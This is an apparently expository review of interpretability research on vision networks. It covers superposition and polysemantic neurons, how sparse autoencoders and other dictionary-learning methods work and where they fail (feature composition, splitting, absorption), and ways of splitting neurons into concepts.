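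Sometimes there isn't enough room for the directions of all an object's parts to be at right angles. In the toy model, features from the same bundle then end up side by side, or the model merges them. Elhage and colleagues tried three pairs of features in two dimensions. All six features kept their own directions when each pair was present less than about 5% of the time, but when each was present more than about 25% of the time, every pair collapsed into a single direction for its two features combined. If this happened to wheels and windows in a real network, researchers wouldn't find a separate direction for each part.

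Overlap between related features can also be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a toy model on Wikipedia text, using the presence or absence of each of 10,000 common words as the features. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". This helps because the two words often occur together. This kind of overlap was more common when h was short or when training penalised large weights.

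Prieto and colleagues studied words, and vision networks may not behave the same way. If they do, a wheel could raise the reading for car windows in a photograph where the windows are hidden. This might help the network recognise the car, but the reading would no longer reliably indicate that windows are visible. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls interference incidental when the features rarely occur together and structural when they are related. It argues that treating related features as independent directions loses information.

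### From directions to neurons

The basic toy model can't show whether neurons become polysemantic, because its middle layer has no ReLU to make the neuron axes special. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to that layer and trained models with five neurons on ten features. They trained 1,000 models at each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest error.

When features were present at least half the time, each of the five neurons represented one feature. When features were present between about 20% and 50% of the time, three neurons represented one feature each, and the other two shared three more. When features were present about 8% of the time or less, all five neurons were polysemantic. The model can therefore produce the mixture of clear and confusing neurons that researchers find within single layers of InceptionV1.

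Another experiment tested whether networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. The task was to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, using 40 neurons. An exact solution needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When features were very sparse, the trained networks represented more features than they had neurons and computed approximate answers. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. In a vision network, the top-activating images for such a neuron would nearly all show its main feature, and a researcher looking only at those images could miss the others.

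### Predictions for vision networks

The hypothesis most obviously predicts polysemantic neurons, but finding them is a weak test because they were the reason for building the toy model. Elhage and colleagues point to a more specific pattern in InceptionV1, where polysemantic neurons make up a larger share of the later layers. The hypothesis would explain this if later features are sparser, and floppy ears are less common than edges. However, the team did not measure how sparse each layer's features are. Later features are also harder to describe, which could lead people to judge more neurons polysemantic.

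Neurons can also be polysemantic when there are no more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored in two neurons. If each feature has its own neuron, both neurons are monosemantic. Rotating the two feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere.

Neurons may also become polysemantic by chance. Networks start training with random weights, so two features may begin with the same neuron as their strongest one. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, describes a mathematical result by Victor Lecomte and others that this overlap can leave some neurons polysemantic even when neurons outnumber features. Shi and colleagues note that the result comes from simplified settings, though Lecomte and his co-authors also observed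 the effect in trained models.

Training the same network several times from different random weights could help distinguish chance from superposition. Chance collisions should mix different features each time, but if training tends to mix features that rarely occur together, similar combinations should recur. A recurring mixture of cars and dogs would support superposition, while one that appeared in only one network would be weak evidence either way.

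The hypothesis also predicts features that have no neuron of their own. Klindt and colleagues looked for these in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs. They clustered the layer's activation vectors and used each cluster to define a direction. By their automatic measure, the top images for these directions looked more alike than the top images for neurons, which the team called consistent with superposition. But their main comparison used 256 directions for 256 neurons, and a set of perpendicular directions rotated away from the neurons could give the same result. They got similar scores with 512 directions, but the scores don't measure how many different features there are. The extra curve detectors in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* also show that some features have no dedicated neuron, but they don't establish that features outnumber neurons.

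Interference is a better test because directions at right angles don't produce it. If wheels and snouts share neurons, adding a snout to a photograph of a car should change the reading for wheels. But a researcher first needs to know the true directions, since an inaccurate wheel direction could pick up snouts even in a network with no superposition. Overlap between the directions for wheels and car windows would also be ambiguous, because it could come from the relationship between the two parts.

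Elhage and colleagues also connected interference to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause large errors. As superposition formed in their toy model, the model became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes. They were reluctant to extend this to real networks, where there are good explanations for adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

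The most direct evidence would be a count of features that exceeds the number of neurons. Shi and colleagues require such a count to include only features whose values one can recover accurately from the activation vector. Counting is easy in a toy model because the researcher chose the features. Nobody has a complete list of features for InceptionV1, and learning a dictionary with 5,000 entries for layer 4e wouldn't establish that the layer has more features than neurons, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary.

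### Three separate claims

People who say that a network uses superposition often mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that features are directions, that there are more features than neurons, and that only a few features are active at a time.

If features are directions, the activation vector is approximately

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + fₙ(x)wₙ,

where fᵢ(x) is the value of feature i in image x and wᵢ is its direction. This is known as the linear representation hypothesis. The main theoretical argument for it is that the next layer begins by computing weighted sums, so it can pick out such a feature in one step. The claim doesn't require superposition, since it would also be true if each direction were a single neuron. It would be false for a feature that follows a curve through the space of activations, and Shi and colleagues cite studies that found such curves in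 language models. Another view treats concepts as regions of that space.

The number of features depends partly on what counts as one. Elhage and colleagues defined a feature as any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admit that this is slightly circular, and it is hard to apply without training the larger network. An image may also have many more properties than the network represents. InceptionV1 has only 1,000 labels to distinguish and 1,024 numbers in its final list, so the labels alone don't force features to share neurons. A shortage of neurons doesn't necessarily lead to sharing either. In the toy model of *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), training gave many features either a full dimension or none, depending on their importance.

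Sparsity probably varies from feature to feature. Wheels and dog heads are absent from most photographs, but an image patch can contain fine and coarse detail at the same time. Elhage and colleagues give the neuroscience example of visual neurons, which need to represent patterns that contain every level of detail at once. Features like these would interfere constantly if they shared directions. Sparse features don't have to share directions, though. For example, neuron 379, the curve detector in layer 3b, is rarely active and still has one main meaning.

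The choice of method depends on which of these claims are true. If features are sparse directions but no more numerous than neurons, a researcher could keep the same number of axes and look for better ones. If features outnumber neurons but are often active together, the activation vector may not contain enough information to recover them. Sparse autoencoders usually search for more directions than there are neurons, with only a few active at a time, so using them assumes all three claims.

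## How a feature dictionary is learned

A feature dictionary is a set of directions, usually more numerous than the neurons, of which a few at a time add up to approximately the activation vector. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* writes the decomposition as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ,

where x now stands for the activation vector. This is the sum from the linear representation hypothesis, with dᵢ for the directions and a constant vector b added. Each direction, together with its activation fᵢ(x), is one entry of the dictionary, or dictionary feature. At a position showing the bottom of a car, the sum might consist of a wheel direction multiplied by 2 and an asphalt direction multiplied by 0.5, with every other entry at zero. Nobody supplies labels for wheels or asphalt, so the method has to find both the directions and the activations from a large collection of activation vectors.

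The idea comes from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in the 1990s to explain how the visual cortex might represent natural images. They decomposed pieces of photographs, while interpretability researchers decompose activation vectors. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, give the objective of sparse coding. Leaving out the constant b, it is to find the directions and activations that minimise

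‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λR(f),

averaged over all activation vectors. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. R(f) is a penalty that grows as entries become more active, and λ sets its strength.

Without the penalty, a dictionary could rebuild every vector perfectly by giving each neuron its own entry, and we would learn nothing new. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026) point out in *DB-KSVD* that infinitely many solutions would be equally good without the penalty.

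Sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation vector, which is slow when there are billions of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead uses a trained encoder to compute the activations of all dictionary entries in a single step. This is much faster, but the encoder may miss the best combination of entries.

### The sparse autoencoder

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this version for vision transformers:

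f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first line is the encoder. Each row of W_enc is a direction, and its dot product with x − b, plus a constant from c, gives a reading for one entry. The second line is the decoder, whose columns are the dictionary's directions dᵢ and whose output x̂ is the reconstruction. An entry's encoder and decoder directions can differ because the best way to detect a wheel, for example, may be to subtract evidence for other things that share its neurons.

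The penalty in the third line is the sum of the activations, known as the L1 penalty. The number of active entries, known as L0, measures sparsity more directly, but it changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training. Stevens and colleagues train with L1 and use L0 to choose among trained models.

An SAE could lower its L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling the length of a direction and halving its activation. One remedy is to keep every direction at length 1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* instead multiplies each activation by the length of its direction.

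Someone building an SAE for a vision transformer could proceed like this:

1. Run a large image collection through the network and record activation vectors from one layer.
2. Subtract the average vector and scale each result to length 1, as Stevens and colleagues do.
3. Choose the number of entries and set the starting weights.
4. Compute the reconstruction and loss for a batch of vectors, adjust the weights to lower the loss, and repeat.
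5. Train with several values of λ, and compare the reconstruction error and the number of active entries.
6. Look at the images that activate each entry, at weak activations as well as strong ones.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) give typical settings in *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit for vision networks. Their SAEs for the base versions of CLIP and DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) have 49,152 entries for 768 coordinates. They initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and train for one pass through ImageNet, in batches of 4,096. An SAE of this size has few layers but about 75 million weights.

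### Ways of enforcing sparsity

The L1 penalty makes activations too small as well as sparse. Suppose a vector is a single direction of length 1 multiplied by a. Minimising (a − f)² + λf gives an activation of f = a − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4, a true value of 3 becomes 2.8.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) attributes a related problem to ReLU, whose threshold both decides whether an entry is active and sets the zero point for measuring its activation. Suppose readings for a wheel entry scatter around 0 when there is no wheel and lie between 2 and 4 when there is one. A threshold of 0 leaves the entry active on about half the patches without wheels. A threshold of 1 removes most of these false activations, but it also reduces a reading of 3 to 2 and a reading of 2 to 1. Multiplying the results by 1.5 restores the original 3, but the original 2 becomes 1.5.

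JumpReLU solves this by leaving readings above a threshold unchanged and setting the rest to zero. Each entry has its own learned threshold, as described in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for a language model. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) combines JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active entries, which penalizes large activations no more than small ones. The jump provides no useful gradient for the threshold, so training uses an artificial gradient when a reading falls within a narrow window around the threshold.

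TopK removes the penalty and keeps only the k highest readings for each activation vector. This controls sparsity directly, but an empty patch of sky gets as many active entries as a patch full of detail. BatchTopK instead keeps the B × k highest readings across a batch of B vectors, so the number of active entries can vary between vectors. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that this lets complex inputs use more entries and improves reconstruction, but it did not test whether people could interpret the entries. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch. Otherwise, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, an input's activations would depend on the rest of its batch.

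The following invented example has four dictionary entries and two patches, one showing a wheel and the other sky. TopK keeps two readings per patch, BatchTopK keeps four across both patches, and JumpReLU has thresholds of 1, 1, 1 and 0.3.

| Method | Wheel patch | Sky patch |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 3.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, −0.4, 0.5 |
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.5 |
| TopK | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0.5 |
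| BatchTopK | 3.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 |
| JumpReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 |

ReLU looks the least sparse here because the L1 penalty acts during training, by lowering the readings themselves. Matryoshka SAEs can use any of these functions. They change the reconstruction loss instead, to try to correct faults that sparsity causes.

Some entries may stop activating altogether. These dead entries contribute nothing and, in a plain SAE, receive no gradient that could reactivate them. TopK SAEs usually have an extra loss to revive them. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes this loss as training the dead entries with the highest readings to reconstruct the error x − x̂ left by the active entries. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which studied language models, reports that the loss removed almost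 all dead entries by the end of training.

### Choosing activation vectors from images

Layer 3b of InceptionV1 has 784 positions per image, and the activation vectors at neighbouring positions are often similar. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* sampled ten vectors from each ImageNet photograph and trained its dictionary on five billion vectors in total, going through the collection about 500 times.

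Most positions in InceptionV1 produce only small activations, for example because they show background. To avoid spending most of the training on them, the paper sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. Stevens and colleagues, working with transformers, instead scale every activation vector to length 1, which makes a weak background vector count as much as a strong one. Either choice affects which features the dictionary contains.

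To save computing time, the paper trained its SAEs on only one branch (the channels from one size of window) in each of layers 3a and 3b, on the assumption that each feature would stay within the branch whose window suited it best. SAEs trained later on all the branches of 3b contradicted this. Even the features most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch had only about 80% of their positive weight there, and many features seemed to be spread across branches. Curve detectors, the study's main subject, were among the most concentrated, so training on one branch probably did less harm to the results for them than it would have done for other features. For features spread across branches, an SAE trained on one branch captures only part of the direction.

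A researcher training a dictionary on a vision transformer has to decide whether to include the class token. Joseph and colleagues released separate CLIP SAEs for the class token, the image patches, and both together. In deeper layers, the class token used more of its dictionary's entries and the patches used fewer, as expected if information moves from the patches to the class token.

Joseph and colleagues' SAEs also cast doubt on the assumption that only a few features are active at a time. In CLIP, the SAEs needed more than 500 active entries per patch to achieve reconstructions about as good as those in language models. SAEs for GPT-2 Small use 12 to 74 per token (a short piece of text). TopK SAEs limited to 64 or 128 active entries still had polysemantic entries. The researchers suggest that a patch may contain more information than a token, since this version of CLIP divides an image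 into only about 50 patches, while GPT-2 processes up to 1,024 tokens. They also suggest that training methods developed for language may suit images poorly.

A mathematical guarantee that Valentin and colleagues cite gives a sense of how large 500 is. If μ is the largest overlap between any two directions (the absolute value of their dot product), an algorithm can recover the correct active entries whenever their number k satisfies

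k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

For 49,152 directions in 768 dimensions, μ can't be lower than about 0.036, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active entries. Recovery may succeed with many more, because the guarantee has to hold for the worst possible combination. But with 500 active entries, a good reconstruction isn't enough to show that they are the right ones.

### Wheel, window and car

Sparsity can also favour the wrong entries. Suppose that the network represents wheels and windows with the directions

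wheel = (1, 0), window = (0, 1),

and that a patch showing both has the activation vector (0.707, 0.707). An SAE can rebuild this vector from the two parts, or it can learn a third direction,

car = (0.707, 0.707).

Both options rebuild the patch exactly, but the L1 penalty differs:

| Patch | Activation vector | Cost with parts only | Cost with a car entry added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelbarrow | (1, 0) | wheel: 1 | wheel: 1 |
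| House | (0, 1) | window: 1 | window: 1 |
| Car | (0.707, 0.707) | wheel 0.707 + window 0.707 = 1.41 | car: 1 |

The SAE therefore does better by adding a car entry, if it has one to spare. TopK also favors a car entry, because the car then uses one active entry instead of two, which leaves the other for something else in the patch. Learning a single entry for a combination of features is called feature composition. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give the example of an SAE that learns "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". Larger dictionaries make the problem worse because they have more spare entries for combinations.

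The car entry also affects the wheel entry, which is now active on wheelbarrows but not on cars, even though the network represents the wheel in the same way in both. Someone who lists the active entries for a photograph of a car would find "car" but no parts. This makes it harder to explain how the network combines parts into a whole, since the dictionary has already combined them.

A car entry can be correct. The car neuron in layer 4c of InceptionV1 shows that a network can compute a car feature itself. In the example, though, the activation vector contains only wheel and window features, and the SAE still learns a car entry. A researcher needs evidence from outside the dictionary, such as the network's weights, to distinguish the two cases.

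The incentive to learn a car entry is weaker when the parts vary in strength. Representing the vector (2, 1) as wheel and window gives an L1 penalty of 3. With the car entry, the penalty is 1.41 for the car plus 1 for the remaining wheel activation, or 2.41 in total. The L1 penalty is still lower with the car entry, but both representations use two active entries, so the car entry has no advantage under TopK. If wheels and windows always occurred together at the same strength, every activation vector would point in the car direction, and no method could find the parts from the activation vectors alone.

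### Splitting and absorption

The same arithmetic applies to categories and their subcategories. Suppose (1, 0) stands for "dog" and (0, 1) for the markings of a husky. A husky then has the activation vector (1, 1), which has a sparsity penalty of 2 when represented as "dog" plus "markings", but only 1.41 when represented by a single husky entry with the direction (0.707, 0.707). A large dictionary might learn such an entry for every breed and have none for dogs in general, which is called feature splitting. The dog direction would still be part of each breed's direction.

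Feature absorption happens when the general entry remains in the dictionary but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. If only huskies get their own entry, the dog entry is active on terriers and poodles but not on huskies. Its top-activating images would all show dogs, so a researcher could easily label it "dog" and not notice that huskies are missing. When the network labelled a husky correctly, the dog entry would be inactive, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network hadn't used its general dog feature.

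In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat splitting and absorption as degrees of one process and prove that both L1 and TopK favour it. The L1 proof uses the fact that two positive activations a and b, on directions at right angles, add a + b to the penalty, while a single entry replacing them adds only √(a² + b²). Jin, Wang and colleagues compare arrangements that rebuild the activation vectors equally well, so reconstruction error does not counteract this effect.

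Sometimes this pressure produces the entries researchers want. Neuron 359 in layer 3b of InceptionV1 responds to curves in two very different orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found that an SAE divided it into two single-curve features and a third feature that still responded to both. Training with a larger L1 penalty weakened the double-curve feature and strengthened the single ones. If a curve activates both the shared entry and its own, merging them reduces the L1 penalty, just as it does for "dog" and "markings". Losing the shared entry looks like an improvement here and a fault in the dog case because people think "dog" has a meaning, but not that the double-curve feature does.

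Mencattini and colleagues found a further version of the problem in images. Dictionary features in DINOv2 often have holes inside the objects they should cover, with different entries active on neighbouring patches of the same staircase or ceiling. A standard SAE treats each patch separately, and shuffling an image's patches would not change its loss, so training does not encourage neighbouring patches to use the same entries.

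### Clustering, K-SVD and matrix factorisation

An SAE's encoder is only an approximation, so a more careful method might avoid these faults. Comparing SAEs with older dictionary-learning methods can help test this.

K-means is the simplest way to learn a dictionary. It starts with a set of centres, then repeatedly assigns each activation vector to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. The final centres serve as the directions, as in the study by Klindt and colleagues. In the decomposition, each vector has exactly one active entry, with its activation fixed at 1. K-means therefore can't describe a car patch as wheel plus window and needs a separate centre for each combination of parts. Ten parts that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations.

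K-SVD allows several active entries. It alternates between two steps:

1. With the directions fixed, find at most k active entries for each vector. One method, matching pursuit, picks the direction with the largest dot product, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what is left.
2. Update each direction in turn. For the vectors that use it, subtract the contributions of all the other entries, and replace the direction with the one that best fits the remainder. (A singular value decomposition, the SVD in the name, finds it.)

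Finding the best entries in step 1 is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case, and matching pursuit can miss them. Suppose the dictionary contains wheel, window and car. For the vector (2, 1), the dot products are 2, 1 and 2.12, so matching pursuit picks car and leaves (0.5, −0.5). Adding wheel still leaves an error of (0, −0.5), whereas wheel and window together would rebuild the vector exactly. For (0.707, 0.707), matching pursuit also picks car, the composite entry, and then stops.

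Valentin and colleagues made K-SVD fast enough for millions of activation vectors. They also had to modify it to reduce overlap, because on its own it produced dictionaries with highly overlapping directions. They report results competitive with SAEs on two language models and similar findings on DINOv2, and conclude that SAEs find strong solutions to the dictionary learning problem. This is reassuring about the encoder, but it also suggests that better optimisation won't eliminate composition and absorption, because K-SVD limits the number of active entries just as TopK does.

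Non-negative matrix factorisation starts from the fact that activations after a ReLU are never negative. It stacks the activation vectors as the rows of a matrix X and looks for two matrices without negative entries, Z and D, such that

X ≈ ZD.

The rows of D are the directions, and Z holds their activations. Nothing can cancel out, so the method has to build each vector by adding directions together. The method does not apply directly to a transformer's residual stream, because values there can be negative.

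CRAFT is a method for extracting concepts from vision networks that uses this kind of factorisation. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, applied it to the layer before the class scores in a ResNet-50. They learned 10,000 directions, about five times the number of neurons, from the whole training set. For a new image, they keep the dictionary D fixed and find the activations z by minimising

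‖f(x) − zD‖, with every zᵢ ≥ 0,

where f(x) is the layer's activation vector for image x.

This avoids the errors of a one-step encoder but requires solving a new problem for every image. The formula also has no sparsity penalty, which would favour merging "wheel" and "window" into "car". In the worked example, the two parts at 0.707 each, the car entry at 1, and any mixture of these two descriptions all rebuild the vector exactly, so another criterion is needed to decide which description is right.

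### Attempted remedies

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE to keep general entries intact. It arranges the dictionary into nested groups, such as the first 2,048 entries, the first 6,144 and so on up to all 65,536. Each group has to rebuild the activation vector without help from later entries, and the loss adds up the errors of all the groups:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m entries. (There is also a term for dead entries.) If "dog" is in the first group and "husky" in a later one, the dog entry has to stay active on huskies, or the first group will rebuild them badly.

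Bussmann and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a language model, by looking for entries that respond to words beginning with a particular letter. With about 40 active entries per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, 70% against 72%, and took about 50% longer to train, but these drawbacks are small relative to the reduction in absorption. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that entries can still be redundant, combine several concepts or be hard to interpret.

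Parts and wholes are a harder case for nested groups. In the wheel and window example, suppose that the first group has room for only one entry and that wheelbarrows, houses and cars are equally common. The best single direction is car. Its squared errors are 0.5 on the wheelbarrow, 0.5 on the house and 0 on the car, for a total of 1, compared with 1.5 for wheel. The composite would therefore come first, as if it were the general concept. With room for two entries, wheel and window would rebuild all three patches. Whether the dictionary keeps the parts as separate entries depends on the size of the groups.

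*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each entry below the top level has a parent and can be active only when its parent is, so a husky entry under a dog entry could no longer prevent the dog entry from being active. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors from successive levels. Training also periodically moves dead entries to new parents.

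The activation rule isn't enough to make a meaningful hierarchy. Cao and colleagues found an entry for words about time, such as "today", that was weakly active whenever an entry for political words was. By the activation rule, politics would count as a kind of time. They therefore also require the parent's direction to help rebuild the child's concept. In tests on GPT-2 Small, their SAE had about as little splitting and absorption as a Matryoshka SAE, and it reconstructed activations better. Its main drawback was that it had many dead entries. Some pairs of parent and child were also still unrelated.

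A tree of dictionary entries suits kinds of objects better than parts of objects. Every husky is a dog, so a husky entry can depend on a dog entry. A wheel entry can't depend on a car entry, because wheelbarrows have wheels too. A car entry that depended on a wheel entry would fail when long grass hid the car's wheels. Each entry also has only one parent, while wheels belong to many different objects.

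Jin and colleagues try to prevent splitting with a penalty computed over the whole batch. Suppose a batch contains 100 dogs, each with an activation of 1. The L1 penalty is 100 whether one entry covers them all or two entries cover 50 each. Their penalty takes the square root of each entry's summed squared activations and adds the results, which gives 10 for one entry and 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.1 for two. Applying it to every pair of entries would also merge unrelated concepts, so they apply it only to entries with similar directions. They report less splitting and absorption in language models with no loss of reconstruction quality.

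For vision, Mencattini and colleagues propose Spatial-SAE, which divides the dictionary in two. One part uses only a patch's neighbours to predict what the patch has in common with them, and the other accounts for the rest. On DINOv2, the best entry for each labelled class, such as grass or ceiling, detected that class better than before. With TopK, the average score rose from 57.5 to 65.4, where 100 would match a classifier trained directly on the activations. The features were also rated as more interpretable, though by a language model rather than by people.

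The drawback is worse reconstruction, mostly of fine spatial detail. The standard SAE's R², the proportion of variance explained, was higher by 0.11 for broad patterns and by 0.37 for the finest ones. Mencattini and colleagues accept this because they expect concepts to extend over many patches. That expectation is reasonable for grass and ceilings, but an eye or a distant wheel may fill only one patch.

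## Other answers: groups of neurons, neurons again, and regions

Sparse dictionaries can merge wheels and windows into a single "car" feature and leave huskies out of a "dog" feature, so some researchers have looked for other units. Some keep the network's neurons but separate each neuron's different roles. Others argue that neurons already work well if researchers measure their effects properly, and that few studies have compared them fairly with dictionaries. A team studying DINOv2 questions whether features are directions.

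### Splitting a neuron's roles

The images that most strongly activate a polysemantic neuron often fall into obvious groups. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, turned such groups into directions. They used a layer with 2,048 neurons near the end of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1, and averaged each neuron over all positions, which gave one vector per image. They then took one neuron at a time:

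1. Find the 100 images that activate the neuron most.
2. Compute the distances between their vectors, and merge nearby images into clusters until the remaining clusters are further apart than a chosen limit.
3. Sort the images again with k-means, using the number of clusters from step 2. Remove outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images.
4. Average the vectors in each remaining cluster and scale the result to length 1. This is a concept vector.

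Neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes, and the method found a concept vector for each. Images optimised for the apple vector showed round shapes with a hollow for the stem, and those for the sports vector showed large green areas like playing fields. But only 52 of the 100 images that activate the neuron most remained after step 3, so the two vectors describe about half of them. Three images with a net-like pattern formed a cluster that was too small to keep.

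The limit in step 2 affects how many meanings a neuron appears to have. For Neuron 1, which responds to underwater scenes, the method separated scuba divers from scenes such as coral at one limit but grouped them together at a higher one. Someone therefore still has to judge which images belong together.

Eight people, three of them experts, checked concepts from the first eight neurons. They always identified the image that belonged to a different concept, and they agreed with suggested labels 97% of the time. This suggests that the concepts are coherent, but the first task was easy, since it involved distinctions like telling an apple from a football pitch, and the team didn't ask the same questions about the neurons' own top images.

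A concept vector also averages everything that is in the images, including things that have no effect on the neuron. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, tried to avoid this by clustering a neuron's top images according to what made the neuron fire. For each image, they gave every neuron in the layer below a score:

attribution = activation × effect of a small change in it on the neuron above.

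One of their examples is a neuron that responds to both hairy dogs and mazes. Suppose that it simply adds up the activations of a fur neuron and a maze-wall neuron, and ignores a grass neuron. With invented numbers, listed in the order fur, maze walls, grass:

| Photograph | Activations | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 3, 0, 5 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Dog indoors | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Maze in a garden | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 3, 0 |

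The dog on the lawn has activations closer to the maze's (a distance of 4.2) than to the other dog's (5), because both outdoor scenes contain grass. The two dogs have identical attributions. O'Mahony and colleagues cluster activations from the neuron's own layer, not the one below, but grass could mislead them in the same way.

Each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron". The network doesn't change, and a new image is assigned to the virtual neuron whose cluster has the most similar attributions. Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the layer before the class scores in three ResNets and separated, for instance, images of lipstick from images of boars. To evaluate it, they cropped each neuron's top 100 images to the relevant part and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. PURE separated the crops better than clustering by activations, and almost as well as clustering the crops directly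 with DINOv2. The ranking was the same with two to five clusters.

Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP is only a stand-in for human judgment here. K-means also produces however many clusters the researcher specifies, so it will split even a monosemantic neuron. The researcher therefore needs separate evidence that a neuron has two meanings, such as a large gap between the clusters.

Virtual neurons are a way of sorting images and have no weights of their own, so it is hard to optimise an image for one. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) instead rewrite the network so that each concept gets a real neuron. They look for a neuron that contributes to the scores of two classes. For each class, they list how much each neuron in the layer below contributes to that neuron's activation. If the cosine similarity of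 the two lists is below 0.5, they treat the neuron as polysemantic. For example, neuron 1660 in the layer before the class scores of a ResNet-50 contributes to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and its similarity is 0.47, just below the threshold.

The method then makes three copies of the neuron. The first copy loses the inputs that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the second loses those that matter mainly for clocks. Inputs that matter for neither or for both are now counted twice, so a third copy, which has only these inputs, is subtracted. Suppose that the original neuron adds 2 for digits, 2 for florets and 1 for edges:

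| Photograph | Original | Clock copy | Cauliflower copy | Shared copy | Clock + cauliflower − shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital clock | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cauliflower | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The later layers receive the same value as before, so the network's predictions don't change. Hesse and colleagues applied this to every neuron in the layer that met their definition and measured the copies on images they had not used for the split. As a percentage of the original neuron's activation, the averages were:

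| Images | First copy | Second copy | Shared copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114 | −9 | 0 |
| Second class | −21 | 125 | 0 |

These figures show that the two classes activate such neurons through largely separate inputs. They don't show that each copy has a single meaning, because the team tested the copies only on the same two classes it had used to choose which inputs to cut. Images optimised for the clock copy of neuron 1660 still contained faint cauliflower patterns. The method also depends on class labels, so it may work less well in earlier layers, where a wheel neuron, for example, could serve many classes.

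Splitting neurons one at a time also works poorly for features spread over several neurons. For example, splitting each neuron that carries the car feature in layer 4d of InceptionV1 would produce several partial car neurons. Concept vectors can combine all the neurons in a layer, but the method finds these vectors only through the top images of a single neuron, so it could miss a feature that never dominates any neuron's top images.

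### Neurons with better attribution

Two 2026 studies of language models challenge the assumption that neurons need splitting or replacing. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared SAEs with the wrong neurons. Those studies used the coordinates of an MLP's output, whose axes are not special. Arora and colleagues used the values in the middle of the MLP, where the non-linear function makes the axes special.

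They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with a grammar task. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones as the circuit, and replaced the others with their averages. They scored the result with

faithfulness = (preference with circuit − preference with everything averaged) / (normal preference − preference with everything averaged).

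If the normal preference is 5, averaging everything reduces it to 1, and averaging everything except the circuit leaves it at 4.6, then faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. They also checked that averaging the circuit itself removes the preference.

Circuits made of neurons from the middle of the MLP were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of its output. SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than the neuron circuits when the team estimated each unit's effect with the usual method, integrated gradients, which averages estimates at several points between two inputs and can be noisy. The team then switched to RelP, which treats each non-linear step as multiplication by the factor it applied to that input, and needs only one backward pass through the model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, and neurons did as well as SAE features.

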